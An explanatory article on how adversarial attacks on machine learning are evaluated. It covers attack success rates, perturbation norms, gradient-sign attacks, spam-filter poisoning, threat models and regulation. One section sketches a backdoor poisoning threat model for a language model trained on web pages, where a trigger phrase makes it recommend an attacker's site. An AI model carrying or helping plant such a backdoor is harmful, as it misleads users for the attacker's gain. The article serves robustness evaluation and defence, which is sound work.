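# How adversarial attacks on machine learning are evaluated: success rates, gradient-sign perturbations and training-time poisoning

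## Adversarial examples, poisoned training data and what an attack test measures

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker may alter an input so that a trained model makes an error, or may alter the data from which the model learns. To find out how well a system resists such attacks, evaluators have to attack it and count the results. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's goals that the attack achieves under a stated rule for success. A low rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was poor, and evaluators cannot tell which from the rate alone.

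An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a trained model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second photograph that a person cannot tell from the first. Work on images typically uses small changes like this, but an adversarial example does not require them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define adversarial examples simply as inputs designed to force erroneous outputs. They point out that the author of a malicious program can change it as much as he likes, so long as it still does its damage and escapes detection.

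### A classifier, its loss and two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers x and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For a greyscale image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, commonly scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The function also contains adjustable numbers, the weights w, and training finds good values for them. A loss function L(w, x, y) scores the model on an input x whose true label is y. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the true label a high probability and grows as that probability falls.

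The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Training holds the data fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker with access to the model instead holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input to increase the loss.

A toy case shows both. Take an image of four pixels, x = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4), and a linear classifier that multiplies the pixels by the weights w = (1, −2, 0.5, 1.5), adds up the products and adds a constant 0.7. It answers "A" if the resulting score g is positive and "B" if it is negative. Here g = 0.2 − 1.6 + 0.25 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 0.15, so the answer is A, which let us suppose is correct. A common loss for this case is ln(1 + e^(−g)), which comes to 0.62, and its slope with respect to the score is −0.463. The two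 gradients follow:

- with respect to the weights, −0.463 × x = (−0.09, −0.37, −0.23, −0.19);
- with respect to the pixels, −0.463 × w = (−0.46, 0.93, −0.23, −0.69).

A training step would therefore raise all four weights, since that lowers the loss. The attacker would brighten the second pixel and darken the other three. In a linear model, the direction of attack depends only on the weights and the true label, so it is the same for every image with that label. In a neural network, the direction also varies with the input, so the attacker has to compute it for each one, but the principle is the same.

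### Measuring the size of a change

Some rule has to say how far the attacker may go. For images the rule is usually a *norm*, a way of reducing the list of pixel changes to one number, together with a *perturbation budget* ε that the number may not exceed. Three norms are common. L-infinity (L∞) is the largest change to any single pixel. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of pixels changed, by whatever amount. Two attacks on the four-pixel image show how they differ:

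| Change to the pixels | New image | New score | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3) | −0.35 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| (0, +0.15, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.95, 0.5, 0.4) | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |

Both changes flip the answer to B. Under L∞ the change to all four pixels is the smaller one; under L2 and L0 the change to a single pixel is. An L∞ budget of 0.12 permits only the top row, and an L2 budget of 0.16 only the bottom row. A report that a model is robust "at ε = 0.12" is therefore meaningless until it names the norm. It must give the scale as well, because 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 25 grey levels on the scale from 0 to 255 that image files use. (The top row moves every pixel equally, each in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. That is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which dates from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial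 Examples* (2014).)

Carlini and colleagues state the assumption behind the budget, which is that a change that is small under the chosen norm does not alter the true label. They add that the right norm depends on the task. When features are binary, for instance, counting the altered ones may make more sense than measuring how far each has moved.

### Test time and training time

An *evasion attack* changes a model's input at test time without changing the model. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied such attacks on spam filters in 2005 (*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*). The filters add up a weight for each word in a message, so a spammer can offset incriminating words by appending innocent ones. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained random words that they made a message look more like spam. Words common in ordinary English but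 rare in spam worked far better. With the right list, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the currently blocked spam past either of two types of filter. If the spammer could send test messages and see which ones got through, 30 words were enough to do the same.

A *poisoning attack* happens earlier, during training, and changes the data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated one against SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter. The attacker sends emails containing an entire dictionary. The victim's system correctly labels them as spam and retrains on them, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

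A few attack emails can greatly change the filter's score for a word. The raw spam score of a word is the fraction of spam that contains it, divided by the sum of that fraction and the corresponding fraction for legitimate mail. If a word occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails, its score is 0. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word to the spam raises the score to about 0.83. In the experiments, adding 101 attack emails to an initial training set of 10,000, about 1%, made the filter misfile so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep it. Measuring the attack in messages rather than words somewhat understates its size, because the attack emails are very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% of the messages they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail together.

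The dictionary attack ruins the filter for everyone, so the victim soon notices. Other poisoning attacks leave ordinary performance intact and plant a *backdoor*, a misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

### Origins

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, trace the subject to work on spam and object to the habit of dating it from 2014, when the weakness of deep networks became widely known. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game. The spammer is penalised for every feature he alters and rewarded if the message gets through, while the designer builds the filter that does best against the successful disguise with the lowest total penalty.

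In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used gradients to poison support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary between two classes so as to leave a wide margin on either side. They trained one on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1. They then copied an image from one class, gave it the label of the other, and adjusted its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the machine's errors on a separate set of images, updating the machine after each step. In the runs they display, adding this one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Results varied considerably between runs, and one image in a hundred is a large share of the training data for an attacker to control. But the method let an attacker calculate a poisoned example, while earlier attacks had relied on a good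 guess about the filter.

In 2013 a group with several of the same members did the same for evasion (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*). They attacked a malicious-PDF detector that counted structural keywords in each file. Removing a keyword could break the file, so they let the attacker only add keywords. When the detector was a linear support vector machine, it almost always classified a malicious file as harmless after 5 to 10 additions. The attacker did not need access to the model. He could train a substitute on 100 sample files labeled with the detector's verdicts, and attacks developed on the substitute were only slightly less successful against the real detector.

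In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that almost imperceptible changes to an image could alter a network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest such change, expecting it to be visible in the object or its background. They found an almost imperceptible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. Many of these images also fooled networks that had a different design or had learned from different data, which made the effect hard to attribute to the quirks of one training run.

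### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to add adversarial examples to the training data, and early papers tried this. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly renewed pool of them into the training of a small digit classifier and got its error rate below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard safeguard against overfitting. These error rates are for unaltered images, so they measure *clean accuracy* and don't show whether the classifier became more resistant to attack. The method was also slow, because generating each adversarial example required a long search.

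*Adversarial training* in its present form comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which sets it out as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over w the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the maximum of L(w, x′, y) over all allowed versions x′ of x.

In practice, each step of adversarial training attacks a batch of training inputs using the current model, then updates the weights on the altered inputs. Danskin's theorem shows that this makes progress on the outer problem, even though the worst x′ shifts with the weights, provided the functions are continuously differentiable and the attack finds the true maximum. Real attacks only approximate that maximum, so the case for the method rests largely on the observation that the loss under attack falls steadily during training. The model also learns to resist the particular attack used to train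 it, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing it with the same attack is likely to overstate its robustness.

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Biggio and Roli recount a case from 2013 in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector of malicious PDFs on a nonlinear support vector machine and attacked it with the most aggressive strategy they could think of. The attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed this surprising robustness to the classifier's nonlinearity. That explanation was wrong. Their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and an attack that followed the gradient of the nonlinear classifier succeeded. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack to show that detectors of this kind were vulnerable.

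In the 2013 evasion experiments, neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool than support vector machines. Biggio and colleagues traced this to the network's output, which is almost flat far from the boundary between the classes. The gradient there is close to zero, so the gradient attack stopped after a few steps. The researchers then added a term that made each file more like known harmless ones. This gave the attack a direction to follow, and far more files evaded detection.

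One altered input that stays within the budget, keeps its true label and causes the model to make an error is enough to prove a weakness, but a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust, because a different attack might succeed.

True *robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Nobody can check every change. For a digit image of 784 pixels, letting each pixel stay the same or move one grey level up or down gives 3^784 versions, roughly 1 followed by 374 zeros. An attack tries a few of them, and the tester records the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Any input that the model classifies correctly in every allowed version also passes this test, so the measured share is never lower than the true robust accuracy.

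Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 400 of those. Measured robust accuracy is 55%, but the true figure for these images could be anywhere from 0 to 55%. If a different attack makes the model mislabel 150 of the remaining 550, the upper bound drops to 40%, and later attacks that fail don't raise it. Only a mathematical proof that no allowed change to an image alters the model's answer can establish a lower bound above 0.

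The upper bound that an attack test puts on robust accuracy can be far above the true value. On one small digit network, Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, while adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel on the same measure made the network wrong on every image. A tester who used only noise as the attack would have reported a robust accuracy of 100%. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

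Even when an attacker has full knowledge of the model, the loss of performance measured with existing attacks is a lower bound, and a better attack may increase it. Biggio and Roli describe such tests as giving upper bounds on the loss, which would be correct if the attack always found the worst allowed input.

Poisoning tests have the same defect. The 2012 attack on support vector machines started with an image whose label had been flipped, and that image did much less harm than the one the procedure finally produced. A tester who only flipped labels would have overestimated the model's robustness. Searching for more harmful poison also takes a lot of computation, because the tester has to retrain the model to measure each candidate's effect.

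## Stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change

Testing a claim that a model is robust requires knowing which attacks count. With no limits on the attacker, the claim is almost always false, because someone who can submit anything will eventually find an input that the model gets wrong. And if the developer can dismiss each successful attack as unrealistic after the fact, no result can refute the claim. A *threat model* defines which attacks count before testing begins by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, and ask for one even when the research is not about security.

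### Goals

In an *untargeted* attack on a classifier, any wrong label counts as a success. In a *targeted* attack, only one particular wrong label does, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so robustness to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. A malware writer wants the detector to label malware harmless, and the people who run the detector may not care whether someone can make a harmless program look malicious.

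An attacker may instead want the system to fail for everybody. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this an availability breakdown in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The dictionary attack on SpamBayes was an example. The attacker's goal determines what the tester should measure, because a fall in clean accuracy is a success for this attacker but a failure for one trying to hide a backdoor.

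### Knowledge

A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the model, and a *black-box* attacker sees at most its outputs. *Grey-box* covers everything in between, such as knowing the network's design but not its weights. Researchers define these terms differently. Carlini and colleagues use white-box to mean complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues also require knowledge of the training data, so they class an attacker who knows the parameters but not the data as grey-box. Listing what the attacker knows is therefore safer than relying on the label. For a black-box attacker, the list should include how many queries the attacker may send and whether the model returns probabilities or only the chosen class.

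Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which comes from nineteenth-century cryptography, the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues apply it even to black-box threat models, where the attacker may not have the weights but the developer still should not count on keeping the defence method secret. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and cannot be worked out by querying the system. Random numbers newly drawn for each input meet both conditions. A fixed list of numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can subtract it and recover the secret.

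Few real attackers have white-box access. It is still worth assuming because a model that resists an attacker with full knowledge also resists one with less, while the reverse does not hold.

The threat model should also specify whether the attacker or the developer moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method before the developer builds the model, the developer can collect examples of the attack and train on them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, suggest that confusion about the order of moves contributed to a cycle in which researchers published detectors of adversarial examples that others soon broke. The detectors could recognise the output of a fixed attack, but the later attacks took the detector into account.

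### Means

Researchers usually describe what an evasion attacker can change in an image by giving a norm and a budget ε. This doesn't specify whether the attacker is given the starting image or chooses it, or whether the attacker can set the model's inputs directly. Researchers usually assume direct control, which is reasonable for pixels. But someone writing a malicious program edits the program itself, and may find it hard to work out which features the detector computes from it.

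Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker's options without using a norm. They distinguish five cases and looked for a realistic example of each:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with a change that people cannot detect | None found |
| A given input, with any change that preserves its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
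| Any input that people would take for genuine | A television advertisement that also gives commands to a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries the required content | Spam, or a malicious program that still works |
| Any input at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A threat model for poisoning has to cover more. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker may have: control of some training data, the model's parameters, test inputs, the source code, and the labels of the examples he supplies, and the ability to query the model. The threat model should state which of these the attacker has and how much training data he controls. If other people label his examples, the attack is called a *clean-label* attack and is generally harder. A backdoor normally requires control of test inputs as well as training data, because the attacker must add the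 trigger to the input.

### Two definitions of robustness

Write D(x, x′) for the distance between an input x and an altered version x′, f(x′) for the label that the model gives, and E for the average over the inputs that the model will meet. Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions of robustness:

- the worst-case loss within a budget, or adversarial risk: E[ max L(w, x′, y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ];
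- the expected minimum distance to an error: E[ min D(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y ].

For a targeted attack, the condition in the second formula becomes f(x′) = t, where t is the label the attacker wants. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the first quantity is 1 minus the true robust accuracy. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divide attacks the same way, into fixed-budget attacks, which look for the most damaging change of a given size, and minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error.

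The second definition needs no budget, which helps when nobody knows the right ε, but an average distance can mislead. Suppose half of one model's test images lie 0.01 from an error and half lie 0.11 from one, while every image lies 0.05 from an error on a second model. The first model has the larger average distance, 0.06 against 0.05. But at a budget of 0.03, its robust accuracy is 50% and the second model's is 100%. At 0.08, the first model's is still 50% and the second's is 0%. Accuracy at a single ε can mislead just as easily, so it helps to report it at several.

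The minimum distance and the worst-case loss are both easy to compute for the linear classifier in the four-pixel example. The score was 0.15 and the weights were 1, −2, 0.5 and 1.5, whose absolute values add up to 5. Moving every pixel by ε in its worst direction lowers the score by 5ε, the most that any change within that L∞ budget can. The score therefore reaches zero at ε = 0.15/5 = 0.03, which is the minimum distance. At ε = 0.1, the score is −0.35 and the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^0.35) = 0.88.

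No such shortcut exists for a neural network. Its loss is a curved function of the input, so a change that looks best locally may be far from the best overall. A few hundred or a few thousand test inputs are enough to estimate the average in the two formulas well, but the maximum or minimum inside it is hard to find and must be found separately for each input. According to Gilmer and colleagues, this problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. In practice, testers use the best x′ that an attack finds, so the measured loss may be too low and the measured distance too large.

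### An image classifier at L∞ 8/255

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, use a limit of 8/255 per pixel as their example of a simple threat model. Written out in full, it might look like this:

- Goal: any wrong label.
- Starting point: a test image with its true label, which the attacker cannot exchange for another.
- Knowledge: the network's design, its weights, its training data and every step of the defence. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows how it draws them but not which ones will come up.
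- Means: he may raise or lower each of the three colour values of every pixel by up to 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. The result must be a valid image file, with whole numbers in that range, and he submits the file directly, without printing or photographing it.
- Order: the developer fixes the model first.
- Claim: for at least 50% of the test images, the model gives the right label under every allowed change.

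An attack refutes this claim if it brings the model's accuracy on the test images below 50%. An image with one colour value 9 levels from the original does not count, however convincing it looks. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that if a developer claims robustness up to an L2 distance of 1.5, adversarial examples with an L∞ distance below 0.1 are worth publishing but do not break the defence. Such examples can far exceed the claimed L2 limit, since changing each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image by 0.1 produces an L2 distance of about 5.5.

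It is easy to forget that pixel values must be whole numbers. Attacks usually compute with fractions, and rounding the values to save the image can undo a change that only just worked.

### A language model trained on web pages

Now suppose that a company trains a language model on 10 million documents from the web, and that an outsider can get some of his own among them, for instance by publishing pages that the company's crawler will collect. The numbers here are only illustrative:

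- Goal: a backdoor. When a prompt contains a certain rare phrase, the model should recommend the attacker's website, and otherwise it should behave normally.
- Knowledge: the attacker knows that the company trains on public web pages and roughly how it filters them. He does not know the other documents, the order of training or the weights.
- Means during training: up to 100 documents of at most 1,000 words each, counted after filtering. He writes them freely, but cannot edit or delete anyone else's and has no access to the company's code.
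- Means after training: he can query the model and can get the phrase into prompts.
- Claim: the model recommends the site in at most 1% of test prompts that contain the phrase.

The hundred documents are 0.001% of the collection. If the company later trains on 100 million documents, a limit of 0.001% would allow the attacker a thousand, so the threat model should give both the number and the share. It should also limit length, because a few very long documents can outweigh many short ones, as the SpamBayes attack emails did.

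The list omits labels because a language model learns to predict the next word of its training text, so whoever writes the text also supplies the labels. For an image classifier trained on web pictures, the evaluator would have to state in the threat model whether the attacker also writes the captions or tags used as labels.

### Do small budgets miss real attackers?

Gilmer and colleagues examined more than fifty papers on defences and found that all of them used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly, as measured by a norm. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attacker would be limited to undetectable changes. The literature's favourite example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Knocking the sign over is much easier, takes no knowledge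 of machine learning, and works in any light and from any angle. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since wind also knocks signs over.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms. An attacker who can try many inputs may not need to change any of them, because he can submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences make it easier because they lower accuracy on unmodified inputs.

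Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this in a separate subsection. He argued that errors that are easy to find and repeat also matter for security, because an attacker can exploit them even if they almost never occur by chance. The right balance between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack depends on how often attacks occur. If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by 45 points, it is worth using once attackers supply more than 5/(5 + 45) = 10% of the inputs, assuming all errors are equally harmful. In one published comparison that the paper reproduces, this break-even point was 7.1%. That figure relied on a ten-step attack, and it would rise if a stronger attack lowered the defended model's accuracy.

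Gilmer and colleagues also tested the digit classifier from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Other researchers had repeatedly tried and failed to break this classifier within its L∞ budget of 0.3. The new attack left each digit and a narrow margin around it untouched and changed the background without limit. A person could still read every digit, but robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically needed about six tries to cause an error. Both attacks exceed the budget, so they do not refute the original claim, but they show that robustness within the budget was of little use against an attacker who only had to keep the digit readable.

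*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues from three case studies and other evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial examples. It argues that threat models should account for what an attack costs. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) adds that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

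This evidence is a good reason not to treat a white-box success rate as a forecast of what attackers will do, but a weaker reason to stop using gradients in tests. Testers use gradients to find bad inputs quickly, and an attacker without them may find the same inputs more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests, for example, that such an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever works best.

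Carlini and colleagues, whose guide appeared the year after the critique and was also co-written by Goodfellow, concede that small-norm threat models are "highly limited" and that passing such a test does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They argue, however, that a defence that fails the test is almost certainly not robust to realistic attacks either. Small budgets are also precise enough for researchers to compare defences and see which work.

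The strength of this reply depends on the application. If the real attacker can make at least every change that the budget allows, the inference follows logically, because any attack within the budget is also open to him. Someone who uploads an altered picture to a website is in that position, at least if he knows as much about the model as the tester did. Someone who attacks a network intrusion detector, which looks for signs of an attack in computer traffic, usually is not. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that such an attacker cannot see the model's gradients, that the detector is not designed to answer outsiders' queries, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. A small change to the features may therefore correspond to no traffic that anyone could send, so a detector that fails the small-norm test may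 still be safe from that particular attack.

A small-norm test is a reasonable first check for pictures that an attacker submits as files, and most models still fail it. In 2025, Rando and colleagues described the problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work. They think researchers should say whether they are studying a real security risk or trying to understand the models, and they favour precisely defined problems, such as norm budgets, for understanding models. To study a real security risk, the tester has to start from what the attacker can do. This is harder with language models, because researchers almost always let the attacker write any prompt. Some now propose assigning probabilities to prompts instead of limiting them.

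### NIST's taxonomy and the EU AI Act

The NIST taxonomy gives testers a common vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots, and sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are availability breakdowns; integrity violations, in which the model produces the outputs the attacker wants; and privacy compromises, in which it leaks information about itself or its training data. For generative systems they add misuse, meaning attempts to get around a developer's restrictions on harmful uses. Evasion attacks, which happen when the model is in use, and backdoors, which are planted during training, both count as integrity violations.

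Each type of attack has a code, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, which makes it easier to say what a test covered. But the code does not specify a budget, so two evaluators can both report testing NISTAML.023 when one allowed ten poisoned examples and the other allowed ten thousand.

European law is even less specific. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include certain biometric systems and safety components of regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks including data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article does not specify a norm, a budget or an acceptable success rate. Providers must declare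 their systems' accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to publish robust accuracy.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

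Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, and a provider that follows them will be legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. For now, a provider that wants to test a system against Article 15 has to choose its own threat model.

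## Counting successes: from attacked inputs to an attack success rate

After defining a threat model, the tester runs an attack on a set of inputs and counts how often it succeeds. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack within the allowed budget makes it mislabel 570 of those 950. The attack success rate (ASR) is 570/950, or 60%. The model still labels 380 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its measured robust accuracy is 38% and its error under attack is 62%.

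Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the relation between these figures:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

Here that is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The formula holds if the tester computes ASR over the images the model labelled correctly before the attack, and counts every image the model got wrong beforehand as still wrong afterwards. The second condition is reasonable because an attacker can submit such an image unchanged.

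### Which inputs go in the denominator

Researchers use several names for the 60% figure. *SAIPAS* (2025) lists "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate", but "error rate" is easy to confuse with the 62%. Researchers also use the name ASR for other ratios. *AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, divides by all inputs and defines robust accuracy as 1 − ASR, so images the model already misclassified count as successes. *Quantum Patches* (2026) likewise describes ASR as the percentage of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count a success whenever altering an input changes the model's label, even if the original label was wrong.

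To compare these rules, suppose the tester also attacks the 50 images that the model got wrong, and the model then labels 10 of them correctly and gives 15 others a different wrong label. All 50 still count as errors in the 62% figure, because the attacker could have left those images unchanged.

| What counts as a success | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, wrong after, out of images right before | 570/950 | 60% |
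| Right before, wrong after, out of all images | 570/1,000 | 57% |
| Wrong before or after, out of all images | 620/1,000 | 62% |
| Any change of label, out of all images | 595/1,000 | 59.5% |

The differences are small because the model is accurate. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested a defended model that labelled only 49% of unaltered images correctly. An attack on that model has a 51% success rate under the rule in *AttackBench* before it changes any pixels.

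Sometimes a tester has only the altered images and not the originals. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimates ASR in such cases using a similar set of clean images, and finds that the estimate is too low because an attack can make the model correctly classify some images it would otherwise get wrong. In the example, the 10 images corrected this way raise accuracy on the altered set to 39%. The fall from 95% to 39% gives an estimated ASR of 58.9%, slightly below the true 60%.

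Averaging by class can also change the ASR. *SAIPAS* computes a rate for each class and then averages those rates. If an attack succeeded on 480 of 850 images in one class and 90 of 100 in another, the pooled ASR for the 950 images would still be 60%, but the average of the two class rates would be 73%.

### Why ASR needs clean accuracy beside it

No attack can change the answer of a classifier that labels every picture "cat", so the ASR against it is 0%. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%.

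Published defences show a milder form of the same problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked more than 50 models, many of them trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. One model had a clean accuracy of 90.25% and a robust accuracy of 36.45%, and another had 78.91% and 34.95%. These accuracies give attack success rates of 59.6% and 55.7%, so the second model looks more robust by ASR, although it labels fewer images correctly both with and without an attack.

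Robust accuracy should also be reported with clean accuracy. A robust accuracy of 38% can come from a model with 95% clean accuracy that loses 60% of its correct answers under attack, or from one with 50% clean accuracy that loses 24%.

### Targeted success

The denominator can also differ between targeted and untargeted attacks. Dong and colleagues divide untargeted successes by the number of images the model labelled correctly before the attack, but targeted successes by the total number of images, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

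A targeted rate also cannot be converted into robust accuracy. Suppose an attack makes the model assign the chosen label to 285 of the 950 images and some other wrong label to 95 more. The targeted ASR is 30%, from which the formula would give a robust accuracy of 66.5%. But the model is wrong on 380 of the 950, so its robust accuracy is at most 57%.

The success rate of a targeted attack depends heavily on how the tester picks the target. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use three methods: a wrong label drawn at random, the wrong label that is easiest to reach, and the hardest one. If an attack can make a classifier give a picture of a cat any of four of the nine wrong labels, it succeeds with the easiest target, fails with the hardest, and has a 44% chance with a random one. The easiest-target method is effectively an untargeted attack.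 Carlini and Wagner note that it needs no change to the 20% of images that a classifier with 80% accuracy already mislabels.

Targeted attacks can be useful even when any error counts, although an untargeted attack should be at least as successful. Carlini and colleagues explain that many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the right label, while targeted ones raise its confidence in a particular wrong label, which sometimes works better. Croce and Hein aimed one of their attacks at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn and counted any resulting error. Excluding models that recognise handwritten digits, this gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models, including one where the figure was 35.93% instead of 48.41%.

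Reporting targeted success is also useful when many classes resemble one another. ImageNet, the standard collection of larger photographs, is usually divided into 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. An untargeted attack succeeds if it makes the model mistake one breed of terrier for another, an error that a person might also make and that few attackers would care about. With a random target, the attack usually has to make the model label the terrier as something unrelated, such as a teapot, which is better evidence that the attacker controls the answer.

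Targeted tests may also reveal differences between attacks that look equally good on an easy task. In *SoK*, a review of black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) observe that almost every attack on an undefended model reaches nearly 100% success if the budget is large enough. They recommend harder tests, such as targeted attacks and attacks on defended models.

The extra difficulty of a targeted test depends on the images. In experiments on three datasets with 10 to 30 classes, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a particular label took only modestly larger changes to the image than causing any error, and that the gap shrank as image resolution rose.

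### Inputs that the defence refuses

Some defences refuse to label inputs that look suspicious. Suppose a detector catches 400 of the 570 altered images that fooled the model and raises no false alarms. If a refusal counts as a failed attack, ASR falls from 60% to 170/950, about 18%. Robust accuracy stays at 38%, since the model still labels only 380 images correctly. The formula that links ASR and robust accuracy no longer works, because an attacked image can now be labelled correctly, labelled wrongly or refused. The tester should report how many images fall into each of these three groups.

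Whether a refusal is a failure for the attacker depends on the attacker's goal. It is a failure for a spammer trying to get a message through a filter, but a success for someone who wants a face-recognition gate to turn away its legitimate users.

False alarms matter because a detector that refuses every input brings ASR down to zero. A stricter detector refuses more ordinary images along with the altered ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of ordinary inputs refused as the detection threshold varies. They add that refusing a noisy picture is acceptable in some applications, while in others the model has to label it correctly.

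### Sampling error

Another 1,000 images would give a somewhat different result. For a share p measured on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. This margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/950), or ±3.1 percentage points, for the ASR and ±3.0 points for the robust accuracy, which gives the latter a range of 35% to 41%.

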